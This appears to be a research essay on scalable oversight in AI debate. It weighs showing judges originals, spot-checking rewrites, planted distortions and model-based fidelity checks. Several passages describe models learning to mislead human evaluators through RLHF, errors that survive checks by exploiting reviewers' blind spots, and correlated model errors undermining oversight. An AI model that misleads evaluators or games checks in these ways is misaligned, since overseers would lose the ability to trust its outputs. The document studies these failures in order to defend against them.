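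Letting judges ask for originals is the simplest design, but a judge who has read only the rewrite has little evidence for deciding when to ask. At the invented rates in the earlier example of suspicious traces, a judge who asked for the original at every trace would see 6.5% of all originals, including the originals of one in five distorted rewrites. If the errors are spread in the same proportions, and *k* and *h* are both one half, total error falls from 8% to about 7.9%.

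Judges might also ask for originals for other reasons, such as finding the debate hard to decide. Tone could influence judges most in those debates, in which case seeing the originals would bring back more rhetorical error than this calculation suggests.

Showing judges the originals only for disputed passages makes use of what debaters know about their own arguments. A debater that sees its rewrite can point out a missing exception that the judge would probably never notice. Suppose disputes arise in debates that account for a quarter of the removed rhetorical error and three-quarters of the distortion error. With *k* and *h* still at one half, total error falls to 7.5%. Showing only the disputed sentence should also reduce *k*.

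But a debater trained to win has an incentive to dispute faithful rewrites if its own wording is more persuasive. If the two shares were reversed, total error would rise to 10.5%. A penalty for unfounded objections might prevent such disputes, but someone other than the judge would have to decide which objections were unfounded. Otherwise, the judge would still see the rhetoric.

### Recording a verdict first

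In a third design, the judge reads the rewrites and records a provisional verdict and a level of confidence before opening the originals. The judge can then change the verdict, but the first one stays on record.

Forensic scientists use a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. This is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner finds a feature in a blurred print because they have already seen it in the suspect's. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) links the FBI's greater use of a linear approach partly to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly connected to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint.

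Researchers have good evidence of the bias that sequential unmasking is meant to prevent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements when they reassessed the prints after being told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko, who found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. These findings show why an examiner might want to control the order of information, but they don't measure how many errors sequential unmasking prevents.

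The procedure also gives conflicting advice when applied to debate. In an expanded version, examiners start with the actual evidence and put the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material first. In a debate, the original is the actual evidence, but it is also more biasing than the rewrite, where the rewriter may have altered the argument.

Legal psychologists disagree about a very similar choice. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 of them how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case, given a word-for-word transcript of the police interview, a recording of it, and the suspect's statement. Twenty-four would have started with the transcript and 18 with the recording. Those who preferred the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence, while some of the others feared the child's visible emotions would influence them. Otgaar and colleagues favour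 the recording, partly because a transcript can be someone's interpretation of the interview. Their survey only measured preferences, so it can't show which order leads to better assessments.

A provisional verdict might work by making judges reluctant to change their minds. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors tended to stick to a tentative verdict they had already given. This reluctance would protect judges from the original's rhetoric, but it would also make them less willing to correct a verdict after finding a distortion. If *k* and *h* fall by the same proportion, showing the originals still does harm, but less than before.

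The protection may also be weak. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, judges recorded an answer before reading any arguments, and some then heard from a single AI adviser. When the judge had started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of the final answers were wrong. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. These judges were reading new arguments, though. Someone who opens the originals after the rewrites has already seen most of the content, and should hold their provisional verdict more firmly because they have read both sides.

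A stricter rule would let the judge change the verdict only after pointing to a claim that the rewriter altered and explaining why the change matters. This would allow a new verdict when the judge finds an exception that the rewriter left out, but not when one side merely seems more impressive in the original. The rule should therefore reduce *k* more than *h*, unless judges swayed by style learn to cite trivial changes as an excuse.

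### When tone is useful information

In the model above, style only causes errors, but tone is also a clue to trustworthiness, and rewriting removes that clue. If tone is a good guide to which debater is right, judges will make fewer rhetorical errors with the originals than with the rewrites. *R* in the formula would then be negative, and showing the originals would always help, ignoring false alarms and the extra reading.

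Some experts in forensic science similarly argue that background information about a case makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how examiners' decisions affect convictions. If irrelevant information makes an examiner accept weaker matches, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Thompson's reply concerns irrelevant information, however, and defenders of tone would say that tone is relevant.

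Tone is informative only if debaters sound different when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose human experts sound confident 80% of the time when they are right and 50% of the time when they are wrong. If an expert is equally likely to be right or wrong, a confident tone raises the chance that the expert is right from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If an AI debater has learned in training to sound confident 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, a confident tone leaves the chance at 50%.

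UK AISI considers it an open question whether AI models give signals of trustworthiness like those of human experts. It suggests researchers might look for these signals with interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, so useful signals might exist without appearing in the text a judge reads. In the conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, people seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with people's sense that it had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). The participants were not comparing two opposing debaters, but the result is a reason to doubt that ordinary readers notice such signals unaided.

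Tone is also less informative in debate than in ordinary expert advice, because one debater has to defend the wrong answer and training rewards it for doing so convincingly. The tone of a model that has not been trained to win might be more informative, so the case for showing judges the originals is stronger when a developer only wants an answer and does not use the verdicts for training.

The developer may be able to keep some of the information without the tone. Each debater could give a probability that each main claim is true, which the rewriter must copy exactly. A debater rewarded only for winning would probably write 99% every time, so the developer would also have to penalise high probabilities on claims that turn out to be false. To do that, the developer would need to know whether at least some of the claims are true.

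## Spot-checking a sample of rewrites

With spot checks, the judge goes on reading only the rewrites while a checker compares some of them with the originals. The procedure has five steps:

1. The rewriter finishes a batch of arguments.
2. The developer draws some of the rewrites at random.
3. The checker reads each of these rewrites next to its original.
4. The checker records every meaning shift, noting the passage, the kind of change and the side it helps.
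5. The developer acts on the record, for example by having a new judge decide the debate.

The sample is drawn after the rewriting so that nobody can take extra care over the sampled cases. If the rewriter's input revealed which cases would be checked, training could make the rewriter faithful only in those. The checker shouldn't know the verdict, because a checker who thinks the wrong side won may look harder for changes in meaning that helped that side.

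### Why the judge shouldn't be the checker

A checker also reads that delay "condemns grandparents to strokes", and the phrase may well sway their opinion of the drug. But that opinion doesn't count toward the verdict, so the debater's wording can't affect the verdict this way. In the formula for showing originals, *k* (the share of removed rhetorical error that returns) stays at zero.

If judges checked the rewrites in their own cases before giving a verdict, they would see the rhetoric that the rewriting had removed. Checking afterwards keeps it from affecting that verdict but creates other problems. A judge who has just decided a debate has a motive to find the rewrite acceptable, since a serious change in meaning would mean they had weighed the wrong argument. Judges also take what they learn into the next debate. After seeing several dropped hedges, a judge may start to discount every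 bold claim, including those that debaters really made.

One drawback of separating the checker from the judge is that the checker may not know which claims decided the debate. A checker could spend ten minutes on a figure that nobody disputed and skim the words "reduces strokes", even though the verdict depended on them. The developer could therefore ask judges to mark the sentences that most influenced their verdicts. The checker should see these marks only after reading both texts in full, because a judge can't mark an exception that the rewriter left out, and a checker who started from the marks would probably miss it.

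### How many distortions a sample catches

Let *N* be the number of rewrites, *s* the share that the developer samples, *d* the share that contain a meaning shift, and *h* the checker's hit rate. A rewrite leads to a catch only if it is distorted, lands in the sample, and the checker notices the shift. The chance of all three is *sdh*, so

expected catches = *Nsdh*

chance of at least one catch ≈ 1 − (1 − *sdh*)ᴺ

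If 2% of 1,000 rewrites are distorted, a 5% sample will contain, on average, one of the 20 distorted rewrites. A checker who notices 60% of the distorted rewrites they read would catch an average of 0.6 and have a 45% chance of catching any. If the checker also wrongly flags 5% of faithful rewrites, the 49 or so in the sample would produce about 2.5 false reports. On average, the check would therefore produce about three reports, of which roughly four in five would be wrong.

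If a second reader dismisses the false reports and a sample of 50 turns out clean, that still doesn't rule out a distortion rate of nearly 10% by the usual 95% standard. If 9.7% of all rewrites were distorted, a checker who notices 60% of shifts would catch a distortion in 5.8% of sampled cases (0.097 × 0.6), and would catch none in 50 cases 5% of the time. If the checker notices only 30% of shifts, a clean sample can't rule out a rate of 19%.

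The table gives the same calculations for larger samples. The second, third and fourth columns assume that 2% of rewrites are distorted.

| Rewrites checked | Expected catches | Chance of at least one | Expected false alarms | Highest distortion rate a clean sample leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 45% | 2.5 | 9.7% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 70% | 4.9 | 4.9% |
| 250 | 3 | 95% | 12 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 12 | Over 99.9% | 49 | 0.5% |

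These figures depend on how many rewrites the checker reads, and hardly at all on what share of the total they make up. Checking 250 rewrites is a lot of work for a batch of 1,000 and little for a training run with 100,000, but the developer learns about as much from it in both cases. In the larger run, though, the checker would catch about three of 2,000 distorted rewrites, so a spot check can measure a rewriter's error rate but can't remove most of the errors.

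Even the measurement needs care. The share of cases that the checker reports, *r*, mixes real catches with false alarms. If *f* is the false alarm rate, then *r* = *dh* + (1 − *d*)*f*, which gives

*d* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

A checker with the rates above would report 6.1% of cases, and the formula correctly returns 2%. But if the false alarm rate were 6% and the developer believed it was 5%, the developer would still estimate 2% from the same 6.1%, when the true figure was about 0.2%. When distortions are rare, small mistakes about the checker's rates affect the estimate more than the distortions do, so a second reader should confirm reports before anyone counts them.

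Even when few rewrites are distorted, a considerable share of debates can also contain a distortion. A debate with three turns on each side contains six rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 2% chance of being distorted, about 11% of debates will contain at least one distortion.

### Why people miss rare errors

The formulas treat the hit rate as fixed, but people notice a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, drew attention to this problem with examples such as searches for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A proportional drop would lower a checker's hit rate from 60% to about 45%, and the expected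 number of catches in a sample of 50 from 0.6 to 0.45.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes. People might become worse at telling targets from other things (sensitivity), or they might demand more evidence before reporting a target (criterion). The average change in criterion was very large (Hedges' *g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The change in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant (*g* = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

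The true change in criterion may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of about 140 eligible results had usable data. But if rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report, a developer can ask checkers to report doubtful cases too and have a second reader sort them, though this will produce more false alarms.

How rare each kind of target is may also matter. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, if a 2% distortion rate were spread evenly over the eight kinds of meaning shift in the drug example, each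 kind would appear in only 0.25% of rewrites.

All of this evidence comes from image searches, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in people comparing two versions of an argument. There, the effect could even be reversed. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. When one category became rare, people broadened it to include more items. Deciding whether a paraphrase changes the meaning is at least as much like sorting as like searching an image, so a checker who has read forty faithful rewrites in a row might start reporting harmless synonyms as meaning shifts.

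Feedback seems to matter here. In the combined studies, people became much more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every case whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that nothing was there. When people had to spot mismatched pairs of faces, a task a little closer to comparing texts, rarity caused extra misses only with such feedback. Checkers normally get no feedback on real rewrites, because nobody knows the right answer for most of them, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for spot checks.

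Boredom remains a problem with or without feedback. UK AISI worries that people who audit AI systems will lose concentration because nearly all the cases they see are fine, and it lists how to prevent this as an open research question. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Shorter sessions might help, though that is a guess.

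Several more elaborate remedies have failed, including delaying people's answers, showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, and splitting the image in two (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Adding a second searcher has had mixed results.

One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But the extra misses returned in a later study that also asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target. A checker could similarly name the most suspicious change in every rewrite and let someone else decide whether it alters the meaning. That person would then see a long series of mostly harmless changes, and might miss the harmful ones for the same reason.

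### Planting known distortions

A more promising remedy is to show the checker distortions more often. The developer takes a faithful rewrite, deletes "probably", and adds the altered copy to the checker's pile. After the checker has answered, the developer reveals the change. The altered copy never goes to a judge.

Adding ten planted distortions to a sample of 50 with one real distortion raises the share of distorted cases from 2% to 18%. It also lets the developer measure the hit rate used in the formulas. Ten planted cases are too few to measure it well, since a checker who finds six of them could have a true hit rate from about 31% to 83%. Finding 60 out of 100 narrows the range to 50–69%, so the developer should pool results from many sessions.

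Airports do something similar. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require a system that projects false images of weapons or explosives into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they spot one, and those with poor monthly results must take more training. Airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. However, the detailed performance data are secret, and the airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways.

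Becker and colleagues tested the method in four experiments in which students searched for letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. Adding 50 screens known to contain a T, followed by feedback, helped students find a larger share of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

The second experiment, with 160 students, is the most useful for a developer deciding what to plant. The students now searched for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared on the planted screens. The more often a letter appeared there, the more its hit rate improved. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found no more Os than before, and when all were Os, they found no more Ts.

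Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain this. A checker who keeps finding planted hedges might likewise look first at words like "probably" and "may", and look less carefully at who made a claim or whom it covers.

In the last experiment, 81 students had an average hit rate of 68.7% without planted targets and 74.4% with them. The rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Planting targets helped whether or not students received feedback, so the gain seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common. Feedback may still help with the less frequent kind of target.

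Students looking for a T know exactly what it looks like, but checkers have no such template for a meaning shift, so the gains could be smaller. On the other hand, the students who found Os no more easily were looking for two shapes with nothing in common. Telling checkers to compare each claim's certainty, scope and source might connect the different kinds of shift. In the meantime, a developer should plant every kind of shift it can think of and measure the hit rate for each.

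Planted distortions include only the kinds that the people planting them have thought of. They may also be easier to notice than real ones, particularly if someone makes them by hand in a hurry. A hit rate measured on planted distortions is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### The errors that survive

A developer who acts on the checkers' reports changes which errors remain. Take 200 distorted rewrites, of which half contain a wrong name and half have lost a hedge. Checkers notice 80% of the wrong names and 20% of the lost hedges. After each round, the developer corrects the rewriter so that the errors they noticed no longer occur. (To keep the sums simple, the checkers here read every rewrite.)

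| | Wrong names left | Lost hedges left | Lost hedges as a share of the rest | Errors noticed in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 80% | 32 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 94% | 16 |

The rewriter has improved, with errors down 66%, from 200 to 68. But the number of reports the developer sees has fallen by 84%, from 100 to 16. The checkers' overall hit rate has dropped from 50% to 24% because most of the remaining errors are the kind they tend to miss. A developer who still assumes a hit rate of 50% will estimate that 32 errors remain.

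A second checker with the same habits misses the same 4 wrong names and 64 lost hedges as the first. Some evidence from visual search suggests that people repeat each other's or their own misses. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. In another type, double misses were no more common than chance would produce. A second checker with different expertise, such as a statistician, would be more useful than another of the same kind.

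Uneven hit rates do more harm when a developer uses the reports to choose a rewriter than when the checks only remove errors. If one candidate puts a wrong name in 4% of its rewrites and another drops a hedge in 10%, then at the hit rates above, checkers would report 3.2% of the first candidate's rewrites and 2% of the second's. The developer would pick the second, which makes two and a half times as many errors. Training a rewriter to avoid reports would also favor the errors that checkers tend to miss, but gradually and over many more alternatives.

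Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* about plans to have AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. Training these agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for, and that the volume of research the agents produce may push reviewers to hurry. All of this can happen without the agents deceiving anyone on purpose.

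Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. It also concerns judging whether a body of research is sound, which is much harder than comparing two short texts when the checker has both. But the mechanism requires only an imperfect check and a process that favours whatever passes it, and training a rewriter on checkers' reports would meet both conditions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe this mechanism, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or automatic stand-ins for it. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. Training barely improved correctness, but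 it made people accept wrong outputs more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, model imitating judges of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming results, errors got past evaluators much as lost hedges do. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, a wrong program could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

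They also found a reason to be careful with planted errors. An existing method, which reads a model's internal activity, detected flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the flawed programs that emerged from Wen and colleagues' own training. The detector was software, so the result doesn't transfer directly to human checkers, but it raises the same concern about testing on artificial faults.

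Later work has weakened the main finding. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The models that supplied the reward never saw the story. Neither the trained model nor its reward could track the truth, so training could only improve persuasion. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

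Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also used a newer model, and the behaviour disappeared even when they cut the stories again, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human supervision. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

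The experiment's disputed feature, a reward that ignores the story, is a poor imitation of normal RLHF, but it resembles standardisation, where the judge never sees the original. Such a judge can't penalise a rewriter for dropping a hedge. Only the checks can, which is a reason to keep the judge's verdicts out of the rewriter's training. A developer should also reserve some checks for measurement, preferably by experts with plenty of time, and not use them to train the rewriter or to choose between candidates.

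### Random samples and high-stakes samples

A random sample is as likely to include a rewrite from a debate about a minor form as one from a debate about a drug for millions of patients. The developer could instead check more of the rewrites where a wrong verdict would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites belong to high-stakes debates, where a distortion does 20 times as much harm as elsewhere. With 50 checks, a random sample includes about 5 high-stakes rewrites and 45 others. A developer who checked 40 high-stakes rewrites and 10 others would still expect to catch 0.6 distortions, but they would account for 5.6 times as much harm as those caught with a random sample.

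Sampling high-stakes rewrites more heavily gives a poorer estimate of how often the rewriter goes wrong. Each of the 10 ordinary rewrites in the sample represents 90, while each of the 40 high-stakes ones represents 2.5. Finding one noticeable distortion among the 10 ordinary rewrites would therefore raise the estimated share of such distortions by nine percentage points. Without this weighting, the result would mainly reflect the high-stakes debates, which may be longer or more technical than the rest.

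Whether to sample rewrites at random or by the stakes of the debate depends on how the verdicts will be used. A health service that uses them to answer questions should check more rewrites from high-stakes debates, because the stakes vary greatly. If a developer uses the verdicts only as training rewards, debates matter about equally and the main danger is systematic bias, which a random sample measures best.

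The developer could also pick cases that look risky, such as close verdicts or rewrites that an automatic measure rates as unusually different from their originals. This finds more distortions per hour if these warning signs predict distortion well. But a rewrite that has lost only the word "probably" would rate as close to its original, so a sample chosen this way would rarely include it, and the developer would never learn that the signs had missed it. Part of every sample should therefore be random.

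### What should follow a catch

Once a second reader has confirmed that a rewrite changed an argument's meaning, the developer can correct the rewrite and have the debate judged again. This needs a new judge, since the first would tend to stick to the earlier verdict. If the opponent replied to the faulty rewrite, the debate has to restart from that turn.

Rejudging the cases that checkers catch repairs very little on its own. If checkers read 5% of the rewrites and notice 60% of the distorted ones they read, each confirmed catch represents about 33 distorted rewrites in the batch (1 divided by 0.05 × 0.6). That estimate is very uncertain, because one catch in a sample of 50 is compatible with anything from almost no other distortions to about 180 in 1,000. Repairing only the noticed cases can even create a bias if checkers are better at noticing shifts that hurt the "for" side, because only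 those shifts will regularly lead to rejudging.

The next step is to look for the same fault in the other rewrites. A human editor's slip may be a one-off, but a model that follows one instruction will tend to repeat its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues likewise expect AI agents' errors to be more alike than those of human researchers, because the agents share their training. Once a checker finds a rewrite that dropped "probably", a simple program can search the 950 rewrites outside the sample and list every one whose original contains "probably" but which has neither that word nor a similar one. People then need to read only the listed rewrites.

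It makes sense to replace the rewriter or change its instructions when the wider check finds many shifts or finds that they favour one side. Suppose that 10 of 12 confirmed shifts helped the "for" side. If each shift were equally likely to help either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the developer would have reason to suspect bias. At the rates in the example, however, a checker has to read about 1,000 rewrites to find 12 shifts. A developer that waits for this much evidence will meanwhile have trained on the biased verdicts, so it may prefer to pause training after three or four shifts in the same direction and check more rewrites.

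Replacing the rewriter also makes the earlier checks obsolete, even those that found no distortions. The new version may lack the reported fault but have another that checkers are worse at noticing. The developer can have both versions rewrite the same originals, add new planted distortions, and ask checkers to compare the rewrites without knowing which version produced them. Any earlier debates that still matter also need new rewrites and new judges, or their verdicts will be affected by different rewriter errors than the verdicts in later debates.

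## Checks that keep the original away from the judge

A developer could have an AI model or the debaters compare every rewrite with its original and give the judge only the result of the comparison. A spot check would leave most rewrites unchecked, and showing judges every original would expose them to the debaters' rhetoric.

### A fidelity rating from a second model

In the simplest design, a second model receives the original and the rewrite and returns a rating. The judge sees the rewrite and a label, such as "meaning preserved" or "possible change in certainty", but not the debater's original text. The second model could check every rewrite in a training run.

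Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, built a check that covers only changes in how certain a text sounds. They gave GPT-5.4 mini both texts without saying which was the original, and it rated on a five-point scale which expressed more certainty. They asked twice with the order swapped, because models can favour a text for its position. On 240 pairs of texts, the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the consensus of human readers, compared with 0.34 for the average individual reader. So the model did at least as well as a typical reader, but that isn't a high standard, since the 129 readers agreed with each other only weakly.

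Using this checker, Belem and colleagues found that five models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased, although each finding was one sentence long. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the average from 50.6% to 40.1%. These figures include slight differences that might never affect a verdict. A judge who saw a warning on four rewrites in ten would probably start to ignore the warnings, so a developer would have to reserve them for larger shifts.

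A model may also miss the changes in meaning that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to grade whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Human annotators had confirmed which edits made a claim overreach. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it seldom changed its verdict after a harmless edit (5.5% of the time on average).

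| Edit to the claim | How often the models changed their verdict |
|---|---|
| Quantifier strengthened (such as "some" to "all") | 45% |
| Condition removed | 38% |
| Population widened | 30% |
| Hedge removed | 21% |

All seven models were small or inexpensive, and they graded single sentences instead of comparing an original with a rewrite. A checker with both texts should do better. If it didn't, and 100 of 1,000 rewrites had lost a hedge, it would give about 21 correct warnings and 50 false ones. Only about 30% of its warnings would be correct, which is no more reliable than the invented traces a judge might find in the rewrite without help.

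*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason why scope is hard for some automatic checks. Its auditor could detect when one line of reasoning had replaced another, but not when a claim's scope had shifted. A faithful paraphrase and one that shifts the scope can both keep the verdict and cite the same evidence in different words. To tell them apart, a checker has to interpret the quantifiers, time ranges and expressions of certainty.

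Even a correct warning is hard for the judge to use. Suppose the judge reads that the drug "reduces strokes", with the label "possible change in certainty". The judge doesn't know whether the debater claimed more or less, and may mark the debater down for the rewriter's mistake. A warning that named the claim and the direction of the change would be more useful, as would having the rewriter correct the passage before the judge reads it. But if the rewriter keeps correcting the passage until it passes the check, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the checker can't detect. Human spot checks have the same problem.

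### Back-translation

In the second design, a model receives only the rewrite and turns it back towards the original's form. A checker then compares this reconstruction with the original, so no model compares the original and the rewrite directly. The judge sees the result of the check. The method comes from translation, where people who can't read a foreign language have a machine translate the output back into their own.

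In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians rated whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do. The 65 physicians said whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and how confident they were.

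Everyone first decided without help. They then saw the same sentences again, 35 of them with a back-translation into English and 30 with a quality label. A scoring program labeled each translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

The main measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, adds a participant's confidence when a decision is right and subtracts it when wrong. The labels significantly raised the average score, from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9.

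For the dangerous errors, however, back-translations helped physicians more than labels did. Physicians with back-translations made the right decision about a sentence on draining a patient's knee 91% of the time, compared with 37% for those with labels. For a sentence about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. The labels were part of the problem, because only two of the nine translations that could cause moderate to life-threatening harm received the strongest warning. The program labeled two others as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning.

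Back-translation did worse overall because physicians who used it were worse at recognising adequate translations. Mehandru and colleagues chose many error-prone sentences for the study. In ordinary use, more translations are adequate, so this weakness would matter more. The translation system and the scoring program are now old, so the study is better evidence about how people use the two kinds of help than about how accurate either is today.

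For a larger comparison in *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Participants judged 20 translations, half of which needed correction, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

| Help | Correct decisions | Cases changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
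| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Written assessment by an AI model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. The written assessment, which is the closest to a fidelity rating, most often led people to abandon a correct decision. Participants seem to have done better when they could compare the content themselves than when they had to accept a model's opinion of it.

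All these participants could read the source. A physician who wrote "drained your knee", for example, knows what the back-translation should contain. A back-translation would give a debate judge a second text of uncertain fidelity, without the original to compare it with. Ki and colleagues likewise say back-translation would no longer be suitable for people who can read only the translation. In debate, a checker who has the original therefore has to make the comparison.

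That checker could misjudge the rewrite because the reverse step adds errors of its own or hides the rewriter's. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes an early demonstration in which the idiom "tit for tat" was translated badly but came back perfectly. Similarly, if the rewriter changes "probably had fewer strokes" in the drug argument to "reduces strokes", the second model might write "appears to reduce strokes", because careful summaries of trials usually hedge. The reconstruction would then be hedged like the original, although the judge's version is not.

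False alarms are also likely, because standardisation can't be reversed. No model could recover "condemns grandparents" from a faithful neutral rewrite, and Laban and colleagues tested only reversible edits. A rewriter that hardly changed the original would pass almost perfectly, even though it hadn't standardised the argument.

Back-translation may not be worth the extra work even for checking translations. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested it on 3,000 passages translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language, using a sample with extra high-risk passages. If reviewers could read only a fifth of the passages, choosing them by back-translation would catch 139 major errors. Choosing them by a simpler risk score would catch 147, including 128 of the same errors.

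A more basic objection to using back-translation in debate is that the original and the rewrite are both in English, so a checker can compare them directly. Back-translation would help only if putting both texts in a similar style made the remaining differences easier to see, and nobody seems to have tested that.

The question tables from Ki and colleagues' experiment look more promising. They come from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), in which a model writes questions about the source and answers each one twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. A debate version could skip the back-translation and compare answers from the original and the rewrite. For the drug argument, one question might be "How sure are the investigators that these patients had fewer strokes?" The answer might be "fairly sure" from the original and "certain" from the rewrite. The judge would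 learn what had changed and in which direction without reading the debater's prose.

This check fails if no question covers the altered detail. The tables in the experiment had fewer than three questions per translation on average, which would be too few to cover every hedge, exception and reason in an argument. AskQE also treats a change from "small" to "very small" as a minor error, and its developers picked the version that best separated minor errors from critical ones. A version for debate would need to ask explicitly about the strength of claims.

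### When two models miss the same shift

A rewriter that treats "had fewer strokes" and "reduces strokes" as equivalent may replace one with the other. A checker trained on similar text may accept the change for the same reason. Its approval is then weak evidence that the meaning is unchanged, because it is most likely to miss the errors that the rewriter makes.

Agreement between models can't settle whether a rewrite has changed an argument's meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-5-mini rejected only about 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted as faithful. Most of the accepted paraphrases may well have been faithful, but the two OpenAI models would also agree if neither could detect a change in meaning.

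Using another company's model should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a base architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity grew with capability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

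To see what such a correlation would cost, suppose that two checkers each miss a share *m* of all shifts and that their misses have a correlation of *r*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*)

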